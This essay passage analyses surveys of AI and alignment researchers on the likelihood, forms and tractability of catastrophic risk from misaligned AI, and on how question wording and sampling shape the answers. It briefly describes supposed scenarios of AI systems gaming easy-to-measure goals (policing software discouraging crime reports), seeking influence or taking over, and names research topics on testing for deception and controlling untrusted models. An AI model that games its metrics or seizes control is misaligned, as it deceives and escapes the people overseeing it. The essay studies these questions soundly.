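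Saeri and colleagues also asked experts what would happen if people took pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. The experts still gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. For dangerous capabilities and four other risks, the chance stayed above 10 percent.

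## What alignment researchers were asked

In the first Russell item, respondents can answer that the argument doesn't point at a real problem. That option would be almost useless in a poll of alignment researchers. Few people make a career of working on a problem they think doesn't exist, so nearly all of them would say the problem is real.

Alignment researchers disagree about how likely a disaster is, what it would look like and whether anyone has a good way to prevent it. The people who surveyed them therefore asked about the problem's size, its form and its tractability, meaning how much progress more work would bring. The answers can help guide research and funding. Researchers who expect a sudden takeover by one machine will study different things from those who fear a war fought with AI weapons, and funders with limited money have to choose among projects that all address a real problem.

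### How likely AI is to spoil the future

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers tend to be pessimistic about alignment. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the questions on to people at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Forty-four people (38 percent) answered.

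In both questions, which differed only in the cause specified, respondents estimated the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been".

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | 20% | about 30% |
| "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | 30% | about 40% |

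The question about intentions is close to the value alignment problem, but it refers to the people who deploy a system rather than people in general. One respondent pointed out that the deployers might want something terrible, and everyone else would then be better off if the system didn't do what they intended. This respondent answered 56 percent but would have answered 38 percent on a literal reading of the question.

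The question about research concerns how much good more work could do. Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with the future of a similar world that makes an enormous effort on safety, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of two hundred years before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for systems that can do most of the work people do. Someone who thinks misaligned AI will probably ruin the future and that no amount of research could prevent it should give a high answer to the question about intentions and a low one to the question about research.

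One respondent gave 66 percent for intentions but only 26 percent for research, explaining that developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, that competition might favor unsafe systems, or that alignment might be impossible. Another put research slightly higher, at 73 percent against 70, because technical work might also prevent AI disasters unrelated to alignment. Answers varied widely, with one person giving about 2 percent to both questions and another giving 98 and 96 percent.

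Some of this variation was associated with respondents' employers. On the question about intentions, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80 percent, while those who named OpenAI averaged 21 percent. The 22 who named an employer other than MIRI averaged 28 percent. Without the five from MIRI, the overall mean would drop from 40 to about 35 percent. Nobody named DeepMind. Seventeen people didn't name an employer, and a few of them may also have worked at MIRI.

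In 2017 Bensinger guessed that at least 80 percent of AI safety researchers at five of these organizations would put the chance of a permanent, drastic loss caused by the field's failure to solve a technical safety problem above 10 percent. The survey's question about research came closest to testing this, and only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58 percent) gave an answer above 10 percent. He took this partly as a sign that the field had changed and partly as a reason to doubt his original guess.

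Other people who followed the field made the opposite mistake. Before publishing the results, Bensinger invited readers to guess them in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. Five of the six who posted a guess for the median on the research question were too low. Bensinger noted that respondents knew he considered the risk high and that this might have influenced their answers.

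### Which catastrophe they expect

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett published a different kind of survey in 2021. They had collected the answers in August 2020 from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers they invited, a response rate of 56 percent. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened and estimated how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had occurred:

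- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems accidentally learn during training to seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans far worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The scenario about easy-to-measure goals, which comes from an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is closest to a misspecified objective. Its full description has AI systems "pursuing easy-to-measure goals, rather than the goals humans actually care about", so that people "permanently lose some influence over the future". Suppose a city judges its policing software by the number of reported crimes. Discouraging reports may be an easier way for the software to lower that number than preventing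 crimes. If governments and companies hand most of their decisions to such systems, the official figures will keep improving while people lose the ability to steer toward what they wanted.

This scenario covers only part of Russell's argument, because Carlier and colleagues excluded every case in which either of the first two scenarios also occurred. For example, if a machine with a carelessly written objective took over the world to secure resources, respondents would have to count that under the hostile single system scenario. The probability for this scenario therefore excludes the most dramatic disasters that a misspecified objective could cause.

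The median probabilities for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. Although the five medians were similar, most respondents favored particular scenarios. Sixty-four percent gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10 percent or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more.

Respondents gave a median total of 50 percent to the three scenarios about misaligned systems, although the three separate medians add up to 37.5 percent at most. The figures can differ because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the separate medians.

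| | Hostile single system | Influence-seeking systems | Easy-to-measure goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Respondent B | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Respondent C | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

All three respondents think misaligned AI is as likely as everything else combined, but they would recommend different research. Carlier and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the real answers and called for more work on the neglected scenarios. The real respondents also weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

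Respondents gave these probabilities assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, so they are not the overall chances of each scenario. The survey also asked how likely such a catastrophe was, and the median answer was 10 percent. Someone who gave that answer, and then gave easy-to-measure goals 12 percent, would put the overall chance of a catastrophe of that kind at 0.10 × 0.12, or 1.2 percent.

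### Whether the field is on course

Neither of these polls covered whether alignment research was going well. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports how about 125 alignment researchers answered that question and many others. Respondents read statements about the field and chose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

Respondents generally disagreed with the statement that current alignment research is "on track to solve alignment before we get to AGI", and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". They also doubted that existing research covers the range of plausible approaches well.

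These answers are less gloomy than they may sound. A researcher could disagree because she expects the necessary method to come from work not yet started. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, so they thought there was some time to find it. They were also more optimistic about making significant progress before AGI than they had predicted their colleagues would be. But significant progress is a much lower bar than a solution, so a respondent could consistently expect progress while doubting that the problem would be solved.

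Berg and colleagues work for AE Studio, a company that pursues what it calls neglected approaches to alignment. They disclosed this interest and presented the doubts about current research as a reason to fund such approaches. According to the company's website, under 10 percent of alignment researchers expect current methods to be enough by the time AGI arrives. If that figure comes from the 2024 survey, it describes about 125 volunteers, not the whole profession. It also wouldn't mean that nine in ten expect failure, because the rest would include people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

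The company recruited almost all respondents through open posts on the forum LessWrong and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible answer. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer account that includes a survey of effective altruists, alignment researchers were eligible if they had current grant funding. The donations totaled $3,720, or $40 for each of 93 people. Some of the other respondents may have been late, since the announcement, *survey for alignment researchers*, states that the company stopped donating for answers sent after March 9. Berg and colleagues found that stricter inclusion criteria made no statistical difference to their main results.

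Some specialists have since become much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The 2024 answers are therefore a poor guide to what the same people would say now. The article argues, however, that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

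### Importance and tractability apart

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked separately about the importance and tractability of research topics, whereas ESPAI never measured whether respondents thought work on alignment could succeed. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written well-known papers on the survey's topics, and 53 (about 10 percent) took part. The survey covered 105 topics, but each person rated only those they knew, five on average.

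Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the topic's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

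O'Brien and colleagues highlighted the topics with the best combined scores and those with the widest gaps between the two ratings. The table lists the highlighted topics closest to alignment. The number of people who rated each topic is in parentheses.

| Topic | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
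| Overseeing and monitoring language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a system to report what it has learned, even when a different answer would earn it more reward. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person uses copies of a weak AI assistant to do a task too hard for her alone. Engineers train a better assistant to imitate the result, and then repeat the process. Researchers hope this will let people supervise systems whose work they could no longer check unaided.

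These two topics come closest to making a capable system do what people want, and both scored lower on tractability than the topics about testing and monitoring. Similarly, respondents to the 2024 survey were most excited about evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and least excited about theoretical work. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability appeal to researchers because progress on them is easier to measure and brings more prestige, neither of which would make them the best route to a solution.

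A tractability score of 3.25 lies between "neutral" and "agree", so respondents didn't think the work was hopeless. They may have thought it needed more than two years or more than $10 million. The low scores are somewhat surprising, since respondents chose topics in their own areas and might be expected to favor funding them. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for that bias.

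With so few ratings, the exact order of the topics means little. Research on forecasting new capabilities as models grow had the highest combined score, which is average importance multiplied by average tractability. All three people who rated its importance gave it a 5, and if one had answered 4, the topic would have dropped to third place. The gap between importance and tractability for eliciting latent knowledge is a little more reliable. The two averages differ by a full point, and the eight raters' answers would have to change by eight points in total to close the gap.

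This gives some support to one explanation of the gap between ESPAI's importance and value ratings, which is that researchers can consider alignment important and still doubt that work on it will achieve much soon. But it comes from different respondents, and both ratings are narrower than ESPAI's. O'Brien and colleagues counted 101 deaths as severe harm, while respondents to the Russell items decided for themselves what made a problem important.

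### Comparing the answers with the wider field's

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled people who planned to attend. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. They estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", an outcome similar to the one in ESPAI's extinction questions.

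| Group | Outcome | Cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | AI, including misuse and war | 10% | 23% |
| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | A drastically worse future | AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
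| ESPAI respondents, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | 10% | 18% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Any | 25% | 34% |

The summit poll allows the best comparison with ESPAI, although it did not mention AI as the cause. That could have raised the attendees' answers, and one attendee said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. The poll's 2100 deadline would tend to lower the answers, since ESPAI's general question has no time limit. These differences could account for part of the gap between the summit's 25 percent and ESPAI's 10 percent, but probably not all of it. Three quarters of the attendees answered about 14 percent or more, whereas only about half of ESPAI respondents in 2024 answered 10 percent or more.

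The 2020 survey is harder to compare with ESPAI because it defined a catastrophe due to AI very broadly, including disasters that humanity could have avoided by developing or using AI differently. A nuclear war in 2050 would count if a well-aligned AI system could have prevented it, and Clarke confirmed that he and his colleagues intended this. The median was still only 10 percent, the same as among ESPAI respondents four years later.

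The 2021 poll's median was three times as high as the 2020 survey's, although the poll asked about a narrower cause and went to several of the same organizations. Part of the reason may be that MIRI employees made up 19 percent of those who named an employer in 2021, but only 2 percent in the 2020 survey. The answer formats also differed. Bensinger left a blank for the probability, while Carlier and colleagues offered a list with fourteen choices below 10 percent and only two above 90. The two specialist polls differ more from each other than the 2020 survey does from ESPAI, so no single number represents what specialists think.

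Many ESPAI respondents called the alignment problem harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't predict whether anyone would solve it in time. The 2024 statement about being on track is such a prediction, so the two results don't show which group is more pessimistic.

Berg and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the alignment researchers they surveyed supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". In ESPAI's 2023 round, 35 percent of respondents said that somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The alignment researchers gave more support to a more drastic option, which suggests a real difference in opinion. The size of that difference is uncertain, because people may agree with a single statement more readily than they would pick the same view from a list.

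Summit attendees also rated whether people working to prevent existential catastrophes should spend more or less on various dangers. On a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more), takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, while takeover by people using AI, such as a permanent dictatorship, averaged 0.78. Attendees were judging changes to current spending, so they could regard misalignment as the greatest danger and still think it already gets enough money compared with the rest. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on misalignment.

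### Do specialists know better, or did they start out worried?

People who find the argument for AI risk convincing are more likely to choose a career in alignment. This could make alignment researchers much more worried than the wider field, even if nobody learns anything new or changes their mind. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 AI researchers see a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and the other 200 see a 30 percent chance. If 50 of the worried researchers and 10 of the others move into alignment, the median estimate among alignment researchers will be 30 percent, compared with 2 percent for all 1,000.

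Polls of people in alignment jobs also miss those whose views led them to leave. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. Views can also affect where researchers work, which may be one reason MIRI's respondents were so much more pessimistic than OpenAI's.

The summit poll's organizers also narrowed the sample by choosing whom to invite. One critic complained that the organizers had selected people partly for their views, given them essays to read and then presented their answers as agreement among leaders. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

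The main reply to the charge of self-selection is that specialists know the arguments best. Someone who has worked on alignment for years has probably heard most of the objections, and may have been persuaded by evidence that other researchers have never looked at. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with safety concepts, which is consistent with this reply. Learning about the concepts may make people worry, but people who are already worried may also choose to read about them.

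In the 2020 survey, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their probability for the scenario of a single hostile system since their first year in the field. That scenario had long been the best-known story about AI risk, so the shift suggests that many of them did not join only to defend what they already believed. Some may have lowered their estimate because they came to think another disaster would happen first.

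Only about 40 percent of the 2024 respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Experienced researchers also disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree* reports that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. LeCun had argued about the matter with Russell in detail, so ignorance of the argument can't explain his answer.

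Specialists' knowledge also helps more with some questions than others. A researcher who spends a year trying to read a model's goals from its internal workings learns whether the method worked, which should improve her judgment of what is tractable. She gets no such feedback on the chance of human extinction. Her estimate of that chance may still be better informed than a computer vision researcher's, but of all her answers, it is the most likely to reflect the beliefs that brought her into the field.

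## What the wording does to the answers

Respondents who have never formed an opinion on the value alignment problem can still rate its importance in a few seconds. Their ratings will depend partly on what they have just read, which for everyone in ESPAI was a passage by Russell.

### How the Russell items could push respondents

The Russell passage presents one side of a dispute and omits replies such as LeCun's, that engineers would notice a bad objective and correct it. People who hear only one side of an argument tend to find it more convincing, especially if they don't already know the objections. Russell does address one doubt at the start by saying that the concern is not "spooky emergent consciousness", so skeptics who associate AI risk with conscious robots have that objection answered before they reach the question.

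The survey also names Russell as the source of the argument. Many AI researchers know him as the co-author of a standard textbook in their field, so some may have trusted the argument because of who made it. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, AI Impacts credited an argument that AI will greatly speed up technological progress only to "some people".

| | Russell's argument | Argument about faster progress |
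|---|---|---|
| Source given | Stuart Russell | "Some people" |
| Objections shown | None | None |
| What respondents judge | Whether it "points at an important problem" | How likely it is to be "broadly correct" |
| Possible answers | Two "no", three "yes" | Two unlikely, one about even, two likely |
| Comparisons with familiar stories | Genie, sorcerer's apprentice, King Midas | None |

Respondents were much more favorable to Russell's argument. In 2023, 86 percent called the problem at least moderately important, while Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave the other argument an even chance of being broadly correct. The wording may have contributed to the difference, but so may the arguments themselves. A researcher can think that objectives are hard to write and that technological progress won't suddenly become ten times faster.

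Three of the five answer options count as "yes" and two as "no", which makes a high total for "yes" more likely. If respondents had picked answers at random, 60 percent would have said "yes" and 40 percent would have called the problem at least very important. The actual figures in 2016 were 70 and 39 percent, so the share who called it at least very important was no higher than random answers would produce. By 2023 the figures were 86 and 54 percent, both well above the random levels.

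People who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale, and here the middle is "Yes, a moderately important problem". In the questions about value and difficulty, the middle answer rates the problem the same as other problems in AI, so an unsure respondent counts for neither side. Even with this balanced scale, 57 percent chose "harder" or "much harder" on the difficulty question, so an uneven scale can't be the only reason for the high ratings.

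The comparisons with the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas come last, just before the first question. Most readers know how these stories end, which could make Russell's conclusion seem obvious, but some researchers may distrust a technical argument that ends with a fairy tale. The first answer listed is "No, not a real problem", which may also work against Russell because people reading down a list sometimes settle for an early option.

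Earlier questions may have affected the ratings too. In the 2016 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked about the long-run impact of HLMI before presenting the Russell passage, and gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. In 2023, about half of the respondents also rated the eleven scenarios, including one in which a powerful system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. According to AI Impacts, the scenarios came before any mention of extinction. They were assigned at random, so anyone with the published data could check whether the respondents who saw them rated Russell's problem differently.

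### How much agreement could be politeness

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Survey researchers detect it by giving one group a statement and a similar group its opposite. If 60 percent of the first group agree with the statement and 55 percent of the second agree with its opposite, at least 15 percent of the answers must come from something other than a consistent opinion.

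The first Russell item is a question with answers labeled "yes" and "no" rather than a statement to agree with, but "yes" is still the more agreeable response to somebody's argument. AI Impacts never asked a reversed version, such as whether the argument exaggerates a minor problem, so we don't know how much the tendency to agree affected the answers. Borrowing a figure from surveys of the general public on politics or crime would be risky.

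The 2023 majority for "yes" would disappear only if more than 36 in every 100 respondents had said "yes" out of politeness. A much smaller effect would remove the majority who called the problem at least very important. If 4 in every 100 had chosen "very important" when they thought "moderately important", the true share would be 50 percent rather than 54.

AI researchers also reject statements they disagree with. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, 64 percent rejected the statement that a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible. Politeness therefore probably does not account for most of the 86 percent, though the Metasurvey polled a different group of researchers and did not present an argument first.

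### An effect nobody has measured

AI Impacts could have measured the passage's influence by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. It did not report doing so in any round, so readers can only infer that influence from the wording and from experiments on other questions.

AI Impacts could have tested the effect of the wording without surveying more people. In 2023, 1,322 respondents answered the importance question. If half of them had read a version of the passage that included LeCun's objection, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would have been about 5.4 percentage points for shares near one half. With four groups, AI Impacts could also have tested a version without Russell's name and one without the three stories, with a margin of about 7.6 points. Both margins would be small enough to detect an effect that mattered.

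AI Impacts kept the passage the same, so the passage's influence better explains how high the ratings are than why they rose. If the passage added ten points in every round, every result would be ten points too high, but the increase from 2016 to 2022 would be correct. The passage's influence could still have changed, because someone reading the line about getting "exactly what you ask for" in 2022 may have seen a language model behave that way, while a reader in 2016 had to imagine it.

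### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts did test the wording of its forecasting questions, and the largest difference it found was between tasks and occupations.

| Round | 50% chance for all tasks (HLMI) | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

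The later dates for occupations make little sense, since occupations consist of tasks, yet the gap has appeared in every round.

The two questions differ in what precedes them as well as in their wording. Before forecasting the full automation of labor, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and predicted when that would happen. In 2023 their most common choices were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and health care. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. Respondents who forecast HLMI were not asked about specific occupations first.

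Respondents to the HLMI question also had to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". AI Impacts gave no such instruction for occupations, so respondents could allow for a war or an economic collapse slowing progress. That might account for some of the gap, but few people would expect such events to delay progress by 69 years.

Another possibility is that respondents thought about when employers would replace people, although both questions told them to consider "feasibility, not adoption". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the estimate for full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's instruction. They also cite the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but describe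 HLMI using Müller and Bostrom's older and easier definition, machines doing most professions as well as a typical human. They report that language models did most of the review's drafting and people checked the facts. Respondents with a few seconds for each question could have made similar mistakes.

Grace and colleagues call the gap a framing effect only to the extent that the two questions are about the same event.

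AI Impacts produced a third estimate without asking for a date. Respondents stated how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need twenty years for the whole distance at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. This supports the earlier date, although human-level performance in one research area is much easier to reach than the ability to do every task.

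### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

The other large effect concerns a single event, so differences in definition can't explain it. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. It asked the other half how probable it was that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

In 2023, respondents who gave a number of years for each fixed probability put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away. Those who gave a probability for each fixed number of years put it 34 years away. A researcher who expects a 50 percent chance within 17 years should give a probability above 50 percent for 20 years, but the second group's combined estimate was still below 50 percent at that point.

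The published forecast combines the two groups. For each person, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the three answers, showing how the probability of HLMI grows over time. It then averages the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N,

where F₁(t) is the probability that the first respondent gives to HLMI within t years, and N is the number of respondents. The forecast date is the point where F(t) reaches 50 percent, which was 24 years in 2023. This gives the familiar date of 2047. If AI Impacts had used only fixed probabilities, it would have reported about 2040, and with only fixed years about 2057.

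Nobody has shown why fixed years produce later dates. Unsure respondents may spread their answers over the range they see. Someone with little idea might write 10, 30 and 50 percent for the three periods, which puts an even chance at 40 years simply because the list ends there. The same person might write 15 or 20 if asked for the number of years until an even chance.

The 40-year period in the list was a mistake. AI Impacts meant the longest period to be 50 years throughout, as it was in the questions about other milestones. It kept the error in later rounds so the results would stay comparable, just as it kept the Russell passage.

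The two formats gave forecasts 17 years apart, which is more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The change over time is still easier to trust than either date, because AI Impacts used both formats in both rounds. Even the longer of the two forecasts in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

### From forecasts to ratings

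Wording can affect a forecast more than a rating. A respondent can forecast any number of years, or "never", and most people have no practice in choosing one. The Russell items offer five labeled answers. Wording that doubles a forecast might move a rating by one step, or not at all if the respondent's view falls well within one category.

Effects on ratings are also harder to recognize than effects on forecasts. Two forecasts of the same event should agree, so if they differ, at least one group was wrong. But people can reasonably change a rating after they hear an objection. If LeCun's reply lowered the importance ratings, some respondents might have learned something useful from it, and others might just have followed the last person they heard.

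The best direct evidence from ESPAI on how wording affects ratings is a test in which adding an example to the safety-priority item made no detectable difference. But respondents could easily ignore one more example in a list. The Russell passage would be much harder to ignore, since the first question is about "this argument".

Surveys on AI and jobs offer a rougher comparison. Grace and colleagues cite a YouGov poll in which 50 percent of the public were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 68 percent were concerned about mass unemployment. In ESPAI, 47 percent of researchers thought that near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues suggest that people consider more extreme scenarios less likely. The two public polls don't fit that explanation well, because concern was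 higher in the one with the harsher wording. The samples and answer scales also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

Small additions to a question can greatly change estimates of unlikely events. Karger and colleagues asked college graduates American-style survey questions about existential risk from AI in two ways.

In one version, the graduates first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimate in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, answers to the two versions differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. A drop of that size would turn 5 percent into roughly 1 in 20 million.

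AI Impacts doubts that its respondents write 5 percent when they mean something like one in a million. Someone who believed that and wanted to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if all those answers stood for tiny numbers too. Only one study has found the effect, and the lower answers aren't necessarily better. These are good reasons not to discard ESPAI's probabilities, but the experiment still shows that some people's estimates have little connection to a stable belief.

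The forecasting results justify caution about exact percentages and narrow majorities on the Russell items. They can't be used to correct the 54 percent figure, because wording affects dates, probabilities and ratings differently.

### Rating a worry or naming one

In every question so far, respondents judged a danger that the survey named. O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey did not prompt respondents to consider a threat to human existence, and only about 3 percent named one as their main concern.

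This is compatible with 54 percent calling Russell's problem at least very important, because each person can name only one main concern. Suppose 100 researchers each rate the danger from out-of-control AI at 8 out of 10, and 97 of them rate false information or job losses at 9. Only 3 will name out-of-control AI as their main concern, although all 100 take it very seriously.

In the 2023 ESPAI, the shares of respondents expressing substantial or extreme concern about each of the five most worrying scenarios added up to 382 percent, so the average respondent was that concerned about nearly four of the five. If each respondent had named only one main concern, the shares for all possible dangers would have added up to at most 100 percent.

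Answers to an open question depend partly on what comes to mind. A researcher who reads about deepfakes every week may mention them first and leave out badly specified objectives, yet agree a minute later that those are a serious problem too. A list has the opposite weakness, because it reminds people of dangers they rarely think about and suggests that somebody considers them serious. Respondents also rarely go beyond the list. Only 115 of the 1,345 who saw ESPAI's eleven scenarios added one of their own.

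The 3 percent is therefore better evidence of what researchers worry about most from day to day, while the Russell items are better evidence of what they accept after reading an argument. The 3 percent is more useful for predicting which dangers researchers will raise with a journalist, but it does not measure how many think AI could threaten humanity, and the 54 percent does not measure how many regularly worry about misspecified objectives.

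AI Impacts accepts part of this. In its FAQ, it notes that some respondents wrote in their comments about risks other than extinction, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. It also criticizes O'Donovan and colleagues for choosing whom to survey in a way that outsiders can't check, and for apparently excluding 20 percent of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, so it isn't a neutral judge. But even a flawless version of O'Donovan's survey could have found 3 percent without contradicting ESPAI.

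### A question about dates, reported as a verdict on danger

Sometimes a survey's wording is less of a problem than a later claim about what the survey asked. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled Fellows of AAAI, a scientific society that gives the title for major contributions to artificial intelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that the society sent his single question to 193 Fellows and that 80 (41 percent) answered. The question gave Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field, and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it.

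| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September, Etzioni reported the poll in *MIT Technology Review* with the headline claim that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away lies "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him combine the last two answers and count 92.5 percent of the Fellows as unworried.

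In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni's reading counted one of the best-known people warning about the risk as someone who saw none. Dafoe and Russell compared this reading to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

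They also pointed out that the poll agreed with the surveys Etzioni wanted to refute. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50 percent. More than half of the highly cited AI researchers he asked gave at least a 15 percent chance that its effects would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

The form of Etzioni's question made his conclusion even harder to support. The answer "In more than 25 years" covers both someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 and someone who expects it in 2500. It also hides uncertainty. A Fellow who saw a 20 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 60 percent chance later would choose the same answer, and might be very worried about the 20 percent.

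Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That headline would also have gone too far, since someone can expect something to happen without considering it inevitable. Neither man was a detached observer, since Dafoe worked on the first ESPAI and Russell wrote the argument that its respondents rated. But readers can check their central objection for themselves by reading the question, which is about a date.

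In a response dated November 2, 2016, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed on the need for data about AI risk, and that his article had provided some. He did not explain how the Fellows' estimates of when superintelligence would arrive could show whether they saw it as a threat.

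## Who answered, and who did not

Better wording can't correct an unrepresentative sample. ESPAI can miss a researcher's opinion because AI Impacts never invites her, because she ignores the invitation, or because she skips the question. In 2023, AI Impacts had no working email address for about 3,300 of the 21,800 authors on its list. More than 15,000 of the rest didn't answer. Probably fewer than 150 people skipped any given Russell item after seeing it.

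### Researchers AI Impacts never invited

The 2023 survey defined an AI researcher as anyone who published a paper at one of six venues in 2022. Outsiders can check who qualifies under this rule, which they can't do with a hand-picked panel. The rule gives a doctoral student with one paper the same weight as a professor who founded a subfield. It also leaves out engineers who build AI products without publishing, researchers who had no paper accepted that year, and people who publish only at specialist conferences, such as those on computational linguistics.

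AI Impacts describes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the top machine-learning conferences, and AAAI and IJCAI as "tier 1.5" venues that cover a wider range of AI topics. The move from two venues to six could therefore have changed the mix of opinions, which might explain why the share of respondents calling Russell's problem "among the most important problems in the field" fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2023.

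A rough calculation suggests that including researchers who had not published at NeurIPS or ICML is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 21 to 13 percent. Grace and colleagues report that 58 percent of the 2023 participants had published at one of these conferences. If 21 percent of this group still chose the top answer, only about 2 percent of the other participants could have chosen it, because 0.58 × 21 + 0.42 × 2 is about 13. That would be a very large difference between two groups whose forecasts for HLMI were only three months apart. Their forecasts for the full automation of labor differed by about six years, which is small for a date almost a century away.

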